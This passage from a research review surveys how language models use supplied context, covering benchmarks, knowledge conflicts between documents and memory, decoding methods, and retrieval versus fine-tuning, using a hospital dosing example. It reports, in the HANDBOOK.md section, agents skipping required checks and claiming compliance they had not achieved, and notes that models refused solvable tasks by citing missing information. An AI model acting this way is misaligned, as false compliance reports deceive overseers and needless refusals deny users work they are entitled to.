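3. It checks the draft against each item and marks the item as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated.
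4. It repairs the parts that fell short and leaves the rest alone.

For the dosing question, the list would include the rule about doses above 450 mg before the model calculated anything. The model never receives the benchmark's own requirements.

PSCI raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. For GPT-5.1, the list alone produced about 63% of the gain. A list from another task lowered the score to 19.8%, and writing the list after the answer gave only 23.7%. General self-criticism without the list gave 22.7%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

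PSCI needs four model calls instead of one and still leaves most tasks unsolved. The list covered 83% of the requirements that GPT-5.1 still missed. In those cases, the model had identified the requirement and had it in the prompt, but did not meet it.

### Everyday records and company handbooks

CL-bench's contexts are mostly well-organised documents. *CL-bench Life* (2026), by a Tencent and Fudan team, uses group chats, scattered notes and activity logs. In one of its 405 tasks, a model has to work out from a book club's messages the final date and place of a dinner after several changes of plan. When the benchmark appeared in April, GPT-5.4 had the best score, 19.3%, and the average of ten models was 13.8%. Models often confused the people in group chats.

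BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* gives a later score of 22.2% for GPT-5.5. It also reports that requiring models to meet only a share of the rubrics raised every model's score without changing their ranking. This supports using strict scores to compare models, even if they make absolute performance look low.

Models also struggle to learn from context when the information is in images. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, July 2026) contains 3,443 tasks using maps, scientific figures, financial reports and other visual material. It distinguishes between finding evidence, applying new information with a familiar method, and learning a new rule. The best of six models scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. InternVL3.5-30B was best at finding evidence and learning new rules, while Qwen3.5-Plus was best at applying new information. A model that can find the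 relevant figures may therefore be unable to use them in a calculation.

Companies often rely on an agent to obey a long policy throughout a task. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents do this in 65 simulated companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agents have files, email, calendars and other tools, and the test counts forbidden actions as well as required ones. In example rules from Surge AI, the data company behind the benchmark, only two named people can authorise a dismissal, and an expense above $5,000 needs a manager's approval in a particular channel.

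In July 2026, the best system passed 36.2% of attempts, and most leading systems passed fewer than 25%. Agents followed a recent request when it conflicted with the handbook, skipped checks, lost details during long tasks, or reported complying when they had not.

Scores have since risen. Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, a leaderboard that includes models from autumn 2026, gives these figures for the same benchmark:

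| Model | HANDBOOK.md score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.6% |

The tasks have about 13 criteria each. If errors were independent, an agent that passed 52% of the tasks would meet about 95% of the criteria. A company that needs every rule followed would still have to check the agent's work.

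GPT-6 Astra leads on ComplexConstraints, another test on the leaderboard, with 70.8%. The test's requirements depend on one another and sometimes apply only under certain conditions, and models have to infer some of them from the input. Current models can evidently handle many such requirements, but the test differs too much from CL-bench for a direct comparison.

### Length, position and distracting text

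A long input can make a model less accurate even when it fits in the context window. Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that a model can accept long inputs without using them well. Some earlier models failed even "needle in a haystack" tests, which require a model to find one planted statement in a long text.

Earlier models used supplied evidence much less reliably when it was in the middle of the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the passage came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it was last. It scored 56% with no passages at all, so supplying the answer in the middle gave no benefit.

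Later work suggests that input length itself harms performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues studied cases where models could perfectly retrieve the relevant text. Performance on mathematics, question answering and coding still fell by 14% to 85% as the inputs grew. It fell even when the added material was blank space, so distracting text cannot be the whole explanation. Having the model recite the evidence before solving the problem recovered some of the loss.

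Models also become less accurate when they are given text that resembles the answer. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, of the database company Chroma, tested 18 models for *Context Rot* (2025). Adding one passage that was on the right topic but did not answer the question lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Last year's dosing protocol would be such a passage, since it covers the same drug and gives a plausible number.

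*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect on more recent models. Its questions concern customised websites, such as a company's service desk, and the evidence comes from records of agents working on those sites. In a preliminary test, the models received the records that contained the answer, so they did not have to search for them.

| Supplied text | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4-mini |
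|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Complete records containing the answer | 59.6% | 65.3% |
| Short extracts around the evidence, with notes | 82.5% | 86.3% |

Shortening the records raised accuracy by more than 20 points, partly because some complete records exceeded the models' context windows. The notes also summarised useful procedures. GPT-5.4-mini reached 89.7% as a coding agent that could search the complete records as files, although it also used more reasoning. Selecting the relevant parts of a long document can therefore help even after a search has found the right document.

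However, shorter text did not help on questions about recurring problems with a website, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.4% with the complete records and 46.7% with the extracts and notes. These questions began with a message and screenshot from an inexperienced worker, so the model had to recognise which past problem applied.

Input length affected scores more clearly in CL-bench than in CL-bench Life, the two Tencent and Fudan benchmarks. CL-bench scores fell as inputs grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. The exact lengths are uncertain, because the paper gives a maximum input length of 65,000 tokens but starts its longest band at 120,000. Scores in CL-bench Life were not strongly related to length. A short group chat with many changes of plan may be harder than a long log with a regular structure.

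Facts can also change over the course of a long document. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of a mystery novel in which one character hands another a knife just before a murder. A reader who remembers only who had the knife at the start will suspect the wrong person. Similarly, a protocol may set a dose in one section and amend it in another, so a model that finds the first statement has real evidence, but it no longer applies.

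### Relevant but insufficient text

Sometimes a model answers incorrectly because the supplied text does not contain enough information. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues proposed a test that distinguishes this problem from a failure to use the text. A context is *sufficient* if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. A passage that gives the hospital's rule as 7 mg/kg is sufficient for the doctor's question about a 70 kg patient. A passage that says only that the hospital lowered the dose last month is relevant but insufficient.

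The test does not require knowing the correct answer, so software can apply it to new questions. Joren and colleagues had a language model label pairs of questions and contexts, and its labels matched human experts' labels about 93% of the time. They then compared models' answers with and without sufficient context.

The larger models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not. Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Relevant text apparently made it more likely to answer, even when the text lacked the information needed to answer correctly.

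Joren and colleagues then used the sufficiency label together with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions it answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. Models can also refuse when they have enough information. Every CL-bench context contained what the task required, but when models refused a task, their refusals typically cited insufficient information.

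### Translating Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web, so a model that translates it well after receiving a grammar book must have learned from that book. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests models in this way.

Researchers gave models material from a grammar several hundred pages long, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. They scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference, so a word with the wrong ending earns partial credit.

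| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who learned from the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The model seemed to have read the grammatical explanations and applied them.

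Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested that conclusion in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). A grammar book contains explanations, such as where a language puts its verbs, and example sentences with translations. They separated the two and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples, with similar results for Nepali and Guarani. A fine-tuned conventional translation model also performed comparably to a language model given the grammar book.

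Grammatical information helped more with judging whether a sentence was grammatical and with labelling the parts of its words. A compact description of the language's main features worked best on both tasks.

The result is a reason to include solved cases in a protocol, such as the correct dose and approval for several patients of different weights. It does not show that models generally fail to apply written rules, since agents in SkillsBench made good use of the flood-analysis skill. That skill listed the steps to take, whereas a grammar describes a language in general terms, and the translator has to combine many of its rules in each sentence.

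## Which wins when supplied text contradicts what the model learned?

The hospital's protocol sets the dose at 7 mg/kg, but the model learned 10 mg/kg from the published guideline. This kind of disagreement between supplied text and parametric knowledge is called a *knowledge conflict*. The model can keep a wrong answer from memory when the document is correct, as it would by answering 10 mg/kg here. It can also accept a wrong answer from the document when its memory is correct, for example if someone mistyped a protocol as 17 mg/kg. A model that always copies the document avoids the first mistake but repeats every error in the text.

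Following a passage that contradicts what the model learned can count as success in one study and failure in another, because studies define the right answer differently. In some, researchers replace a true fact in the passage with a false one and count the false one as correct, so a model that always copies the passage gets full marks. In others, the true answer is correct whatever the passage contains. These tests need accurate passages as well as false ones, because otherwise a model could get full marks by ignoring every passage.

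### Swapped names and persuasive passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and asked again. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". To measure this, they calculated a memorisation ratio:

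memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

When the answer named in a passage was replaced with another name, a model fine-tuned on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one fine-tuned on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither name. The tendency to give the original answer rose with model size, but further training on altered passages almost eliminated it.

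Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, showed that the result depended on how the false text was made. Swapping a name leaves clues that the text is false, as in a passage that calls London the American capital and places the Washington Monument there. When ChatGPT instead wrote a coherent passage supporting the false answer, models usually accepted it. With two such passages in the prompt, GPT-4 chose its remembered answer over the opposing one only 8.9% of the time.

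That figure rose to about 65% when the prompt contained one passage for each side. GPT-4 kept its own answer about half the time even when two passages contradicted it and one supported it. If a hospital's search returns both its own protocol and the published guideline, the model may follow the guideline because it matches what the model learned.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both kinds of error with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They altered the correct answer in each document by different amounts, for example multiplying a dose by a factor from 0.1 to 10. GPT-4o used the document's answer 90% of the time when only the document was right, but it also adopted the document's error 61% of the time when only its memory was right. Claude Opus adopted the error 31% of the time.

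Models were less likely to adopt a supplied figure the further it was from their own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer when the document gave the true figure of 30 mg or a false 45 mg, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. By this pattern, a model would probably accept the hospital's 490 mg in place of 700 mg, but it would probably also accept 900 mg from a wrong document.

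A model was also 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to adopt the document's answer for each 10-point rise in the probability it gave its own. Wu and colleagues used this confidence to choose between the two answers. They ranked the model's confidence with and without the document against its usual confidence in each case, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicts from 61.5% to 75.4%, although the model also more often kept its own answer when that was wrong.

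### What affects the choice

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow the supplied text or keep to what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these studies examined different situations, and tested five models on 450 questions in which a single sentence contradicted the correct answer.

| Situation | Main influence on the answer | How often models followed the false sentence |
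|---|---|---|
| The model receives only the sentence and the question | How coherent the text is | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 99.1%; GPT-5.5: 98.4% |
| The model has already given its own answer | How well it knows the fact | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 85.1%; GPT-5.5: 84.0% |
| The prompt names the source to use | The instruction | Near 100% if told to use the document; 6% to 71%, depending on the model, if told to use its own knowledge |

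In the second situation, all five models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was popular on Wikipedia. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time for the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% for the most-viewed. Some of the questions are obscure enough that a model may never have learned the correct answer, so the high figures in the first row do not only measure how often text overrides knowledge.

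The same problem affects comparisons between large and small models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models in *Memory vs. Context?* and found that larger models kept their learned answers more often. But some of the smallest models followed the false text because they had no learned answer to keep. Even without conflicting text, they could not name a single author in the set of book questions.

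Small changes to the prompt could reverse the outcome. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing a plain question as a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of answers drawn from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one older model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but the same text often lowered the rate in other model families. Later training had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and one version of Mistral's Ministral 3 rely on it more. Only a longer, coherent passage supporting the false answer made that answer more likely in all 31 models.

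The wording of a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented 3,462 false facts to 18 models in 19 styles. Reminders ("Remember that…"), formal language and appeals to an authority persuaded the models more often than average, while hedged claims and claims attributed to somebody's brother persuaded them less. A protocol that states its rule directly is therefore more likely to override what a model learned than an email saying that the dose might have changed.

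Facts that often change may be especially hard to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026), a keynote on work by a University of Copenhagen group, reports that frequent change was the most consistent sign that a model would resist new text. This would be a problem for retrieval, because these are the facts that most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but most of those questions concerned stable facts such as a film's director.

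Augenstein also reports that conflicts are rare in real retrieved text, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given. The percentages in these experiments help explain what influences a model, but not how often a working system makes such errors.

### Asking a model to check the text

Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that telling a model to verify a passage before using it can backfire. They used 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, a language model wrote one passage supporting the true answer, one supporting a plausible false answer, and one that left the question open. They also asked each model the questions without any passage, to find out what it already knew.

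A *baseline* prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give whichever answer it judged correct. A *verify* prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or decline. The table shows results for events before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

| Model | False passage: accepted its answer, baseline → verify | True passage: answered correctly, baseline → verify |
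|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |

The verify prompt made every model worse with both kinds of passage. Without it, GPT-5.1 had answered 958 questions correctly whether the passage was true or false. With the prompt, it accepted the false passage and declined to answer from the true one on 186 of those questions.

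The harm seems to come from the prompt's other instruction, which gave the passage priority over the model's knowledge. Lai and Huang tried to separate the effects of the two instructions using 902 questions about events after the cutoffs. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the false answer 82.3% of the time with the baseline prompt, 97.3% when told to put the passage first without checking it, and 95.6% with the verify prompt. Checking helped slightly, but not enough to offset the priority rule. The prompts also differed in wording, which may have affected the results. Because the passages gave no source, the model could check little beyond relevance and coherence, and a well-written false passage has both.

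A different prompt included a warning that passages might be misleading and an instruction to put the model's own knowledge first. For the older events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the verify prompt, and accuracy on true passages changed by less than one percentage point. It helped much less with events after the cutoff, where o4-mini still accepted 75.2% of the false answers. The models could answer at most 10% of those questions unaided, so they rarely had a correct answer to use instead.

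The same language model wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no person checked the grades. A second model gave the same grade to 92% of a sample of answers, so the grades are probably reliable enough to show differences of 30 or 50 points.

### When the judge creates the effect

The grading method matters more when the effect is small. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short data records about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write each record out in sentences. Some records were true, some contained false substitutions, and others described fictional people and places. If contradicting what a model has learned interferes with this task, models should reproduce the false records less faithfully.

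Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, graded the sentences for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and its average grade was only 0.049 points lower for the false records than for the true ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the same sentences, the gap was 0.177 points, between three and four times as large. Kimi's grades agreed much better with people's. On a sample kept back for checking, its agreement score was 0.711, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.350 for DeepSeek.

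Even the smaller penalty may come from the judge, Kimi, which was more generous than human graders by 0.35 points for true records but only 0.16 for false ones. That 0.19-point difference is larger than the penalty. Models did sometimes clearly correct a record. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given a record dating the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote the correct year, 1620. But models seem to make far fewer such corrections when restating a record than when answering a question about the world, perhaps because they are not asked what is true.

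### Memory heads and context heads

The attention part of a transformer layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and can move different information between tokens. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reported that some heads in the middle and later layers, called *memory heads*, mainly bring remembered facts to the point where the model produces its answer, while others, called *context heads*, mainly bring facts from the prompt. If each head did only one of these, engineers could resolve a conflict by switching off the unwanted kind.

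Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can change with the prompt. They asked a small Google model about capital cities, using prompts that stated a false capital in one sentence, and switched off heads one at a time. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the false capital, and for two of the four heads, removal had the opposite effect. Removing one of these heads raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence but lowered it by 17 with the paragraph.

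Removing several heads together also had unpredictable effects. With the persuasive paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 3%. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 12%, and removing three raised it to 24%, but removing ten raised it only to 14%. This is probably because later heads work on the output of earlier ones, so removing one head changes what the others do.

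Li and colleagues therefore proposed JuICE, a method that runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few heads whose effect is consistent across several kinds of conflict, and the second run adds scaled copies of those outputs. JuICE can push a model towards its memory or towards the text, but someone has to choose which. It outperformed the alternatives in most of their tests.

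### Making a model follow the text

*Contrastive decoding* changes how the model selects each token. The software runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

final score = (1 + α) · score with document − α · score without document

Suppose that with the protocol in the prompt, the model's scores are 2.0 for "490" and 2.5 for "700", so it would answer 700. Without the protocol, the scores are −1.0 and 3.0. The protocol raises the score for "490" by 3.0, but "700" still scores higher. With α set to 1, the final scores are 5.0 for "490" and 2.0 for "700", so the model answers 490 instead.

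An early version, CAD, uses the same α throughout. AdaCAD raises α when the document changes the model's predictions more. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) sets α separately for each token, because the document and the model disagree mostly on a few names and numbers. On passages with swapped answers, Llama 3 8B followed the text 70.2% of the time without any such method, 84.2% with AdaCAD and 88.2% with FIDES. This test measures only whether the model follows the text, and Yu and colleagues warn that their method can make a model follow wrong evidence.

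Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain that a measure of disagreement cannot solve this problem because the two sources are equally far apart whichever is wrong. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B wrong documents, AdaCAD's average α was 0.375 for questions the model could answer unaided and 0.367 for the others. Of the questions it could answer unaided, the ordinary model answered about 20% wrongly and AdaCAD about 70%. Most of the additional errors were on questions the ordinary model had declined to answer.

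### Which dose should the model give?

To choose between two sources, a system needs to know how reliable each one is. Let π be the probability that a document of this kind is right, and m the probability that the model's remembered answer is right. If errors in the two sources are independent, the probabilities after they disagree are roughly:

document right = π(1 − m) / (1 − πm)

memory right = (1 − π)m / (1 − πm)

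neither right = (1 − π)(1 − m) / (1 − πm)

Dividing by 1 − πm excludes cases where the document and the model are both right, because they would then agree. The document's answer is more likely to be right than the model's whenever π is larger than m.

ClashEval provides a realistic value for m. On its drug-dose questions, GPT-4o gave its unaided answers an average probability of 0.82 but got 58% of them right. The table uses both figures. The values of π, 0.98 for a checked hospital protocol and 0.5 for an unverified web page, are assumptions.

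| Document giving 490 mg | m | 490 mg right | 700 mg right | Neither right | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital protocol, π = 0.98 | 0.82 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 490 mg |
| Hospital protocol, π = 0.98 | 0.58 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 490 mg |
| Web page, π = 0.5 | 0.82 | 15% | 69% | 15% | 700 mg |
| Web page, π = 0.5 | 0.58 | 30% | 41% | 30% | Decline to answer |

The last column assumes that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero, so the best policy is to answer only if one option is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital should set a higher threshold, because a wrong dose does more harm than a right one does good. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the threshold would be 90%. The first row would fall just short, at 89.8%, and the second would pass. Overconfidence in what the model learned can therefore prevent a correct answer even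 when the document is very reliable.

These numbers still overstate how reliable the model's memory is here. The doctor is asking what this hospital gives, but the model learned what a guideline recommends. That is evidence about the hospital only to the extent that hospitals follow the guideline, so m should be lower than the model's confidence in the guideline. For a local rule, the hospital's document nearly defines the right answer.

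### A system with an adjustable prior

Statisticians call π a *prior* because it is an estimate made before considering the evidence in a particular case. Pham Van and Tran proved that no fixed rule can be best for every value of π. With the scoring above, a system that always follows the document has an average score of 2π − 1, which is 0.8 if 90% of the documents are right and −0.5 if 25% are. A system that always follows its memory scores the same in both cases, which is worse than following the document in the first case and possibly better in the second.

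GRACE is a set of questions that come with facts from Wikidata. Each question appears four times, with the necessary facts correct, missing, false, or mixed with false copies. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, existing methods that followed the supplied facts or let the model choose whether to follow them scored 64 to 72 when the facts were correct and −57 to −74 when they were false.

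Their own system works in four steps:

1. The model writes notes on what it knows about the supplied facts, in six separate runs. A note that appears in every run is more likely to be knowledge than a guess.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true.
3. The model states separately what the document supports and what it knows.
4. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, adjusts the document's answers for π, and responds only if the best one exceeds 50%.

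The adjustment multiplies the odds of an answer:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of correct documents in the classifier's training data, which was 0.25. If the classifier gives the document's answer a probability of 0.40, that probability rises to 0.99 when the user sets π to 0.98 and falls to 0.18 when π is set to 0.10.

The system scored 45.3 on GRACE, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. When Pham Van and Tran varied the share of correct documents and set π to match, the system did best when many documents were wrong, and its advantage disappeared when nearly all were correct.

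The system transferred less well to other material. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained deliberate errors, the Llama version beat several other methods but scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. The classifier's probabilities were also far too high, averaging 0.49 for answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, which the models mostly could not answer unaided, the Qwen version scored 2.0 and the ordinary model scored 11.4. The system combines what the model learned with what the documents say, so it helps little when either source lacks the relevant information, and models usually know nothing about the contents of private documents.

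### Private documents and web pages

For a curated private collection, π is high and the model has seldom learned the local answer, so the prompt should give the documents priority over what the model learned. Contrastive decoding is also defensible. Staff can estimate π by checking a sample of the documents, such as a hundred dosing rules, against the decisions of the committee that approved them. They should also leave the published guideline out of the prompt or label it as superseded, because models tend to follow a passage that matches what they learned in training.

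What the model learned can still be used to catch gross errors in the supplied text. A protocol of 7 mg/kg is a plausible local variation on 10 mg/kg, but 70 mg/kg looks like a misplaced decimal point. The software could send any such difference to a pharmacist.

For unverified web pages, π is lower and varies from site to site. A prompt that warns of misleading text and tells the model to put its own knowledge first is safer for well-known facts. It helps little with recent events or obscure subjects, because the model has no reliable memory of them. In those cases, the system needs better sources or permission to decline to answer. A prompt that mixes both kinds of text should label each passage with its origin and state which has priority, because one instruction cannot suit both.

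The model can also report the disagreement. If it answers that the dose is 490 mg under the hospital's protocol and that the published guideline would give 700 mg, the doctor can notice an error in either source.

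## Which works best in direct comparison: prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning?

A fair comparison would test one model on the same questions, changing only how it receives the missing knowledge. The best-known early comparisons compared a specialist model from one company with a general model from another, so their results depended on the models as well as the methods. Tests that keep the model fixed are more informative, but the best method varies from test to test.

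### Specialist models against general ones

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, trained on both financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4, a general model. The table also gives the range of scores for three earlier general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B. In each row, BloombergGPT and GPT-4 received the same number of worked examples.

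| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Earlier general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 50.6 to 53.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 86.0 | 73.2 to 79.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 55.6 to 61.0 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 27.9 to 36.3 |

GPT-4 clearly beat BloombergGPT on the questions about financial reports, which require calculation, and lost only on finding names. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because it is larger, and OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions. Financial training probably still helped compared with other models of the time, since BloombergGPT beat BLOOM-176B on all four tasks with less than a third as many weights.

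Small models fine-tuned for a single task still did well against GPT-4, with one scoring 95.4 on the headlines. An older statistical method scored 82.7 at finding names when trained on similar financial agreements, but only 17.2 when trained on general text. These models had learned to label a particular kind of text, which is different from knowing more about finance.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, made a similar comparison in medicine. They gave GPT-4 no medical training and used a prompting method called Medprompt:

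1. GPT-4 answers practice questions from the exam's training set and writes out its reasoning. The software keeps only the questions it answers correctly.
2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

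On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with only five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. Medprompt's written reasoning contributed most to the improvement, at about 3.4 percentage points, while its examples and repeated voting contributed about 2.2 points each.

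This comparison does not isolate the effect of prompting from that of fine-tuning, because the two systems used different base models and Med-PaLM 2 also relied on elaborate prompting, with as many as 44 model calls for one question. Medprompt needs a stock of solved questions from the same exam and a fixed list of options to vote on, which a doctor asking about a dose does not have. GPT-4 had probably also learned most of the medicine that the exam covers, so the test is weak evidence about how to supply knowledge that a model lacks.

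Within a year, a newer model had made much of Medprompt unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. It scored 96.0% on MedQA without examples. Adding five examples lowered its score, but voting over several answers still helped. On 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after the model's knowledge cutoff, o1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

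### Tests that keep the model fixed

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of the two methods. According to Abonizio and colleagues' summary, it found that retrieval added knowledge more effectively than further training on text, and that training worked better when the text included paraphrases. Retrieval's advantage depends on how good the training is, since training on EntiGraph's more varied text later achieved most of the gain from retrieval.

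A 2024 Microsoft study of agriculture by Balaguer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on generated questions and answers improved results, and that adding retrieval improved them further. But training on questions and answers can also teach a model the form of the test, so the gain from fine-tuning may not all come from new knowledge.

Abonizio and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning on the seven-billion-weight Llama 2, using 468 questions about 117 news articles published after the model was trained. Retrieving the single best-matching article by keyword search worked almost as well as giving the model the correct article. Retrieving five shorter chunks worked much worse. Training the model on the articles and on versions of them rewritten in four styles worked nearly as well as retrieving whole articles.

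One of those four styles was questions and answers. GPT-4o wrote both these and the test questions, so the training may have included questions similar to those in the test. Without that style, training came close to the accuracy of retrieving chunks but did not match it.

Retrieval also lowered accuracy on seven unrelated tests, and by more than all but one of the training methods did. The system added a news article to every question, even one about everyday physics. Searching only when necessary would avoid much of this loss.

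Retrieval did worse in *Select to Know* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights on MedQA and on Chinese exams in law and finance. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over five attempts.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.5 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Five worked examples | 33.8 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| Basic retrieval | 34.2 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
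| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.4 | 15.3 | 23.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.1 | 21.1 | 22.6 |
| Select2Know | 38.6 | 26.2 | 25.8 |

Select2Know, the team's own method, has the model answer each generated training question twice, once with the source passage and once without. It then builds a combined answer a few tokens at a time, choosing whichever version the model was more confident about, after adjusting for overconfidence. Fine-tuning on these answers gives more weight to tokens the model predicted wrongly or was unsure of. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model on questions that combine several pieces of knowledge.

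All the scores are low. On MedQA, the untrained model scored 33.5%, while guessing would give 25%. The reinforcement learning also rewarded answers in the required format, so some of the gains may come from learning the format instead of more law or finance. The retrieval system used keyword search, which may work poorly on exam questions that describe a situation without naming the rule or disease.

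*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, April 2026) reports a simpler experiment, comparing Gemma 3, a general Google model with four billion weights, to MedGemma, a version adapted to medicine. Each model answered all 1,273 MedQA questions three times, with and without retrieval.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
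|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

The 6.8-point advantage from medical training is far too large to be due to chance, but both changes from retrieval, a gain of 0.9 points and a loss of 1.9, could be.

The search collection, made up of explanations written for a different set of medical exam questions, was broad but not an authoritative reference work. Buskila also suggests that a small model may struggle to combine three new passages with a long case description, and that MedGemma had probably learned much of the material already. Kim and colleagues found a similar lack of benefit when they gave strong models a public medical library.

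Buskila compared two existing models, so the experiment leaves out the cost of the medical training. An organisation can often download a specialist model for a major field such as medicine, but not one trained on its internal rules.

Differences in subject matter probably explain much of the disagreement among these tests. Medical exams cover public, fairly stable knowledge a model may have partly learned, and many questions require reasoning about a case. The news questions were about events the model could not have known, and a single article contained each answer. The hospital's rule of 7 mg/kg is much more like the news facts than the exam material.

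### Recent and older memories

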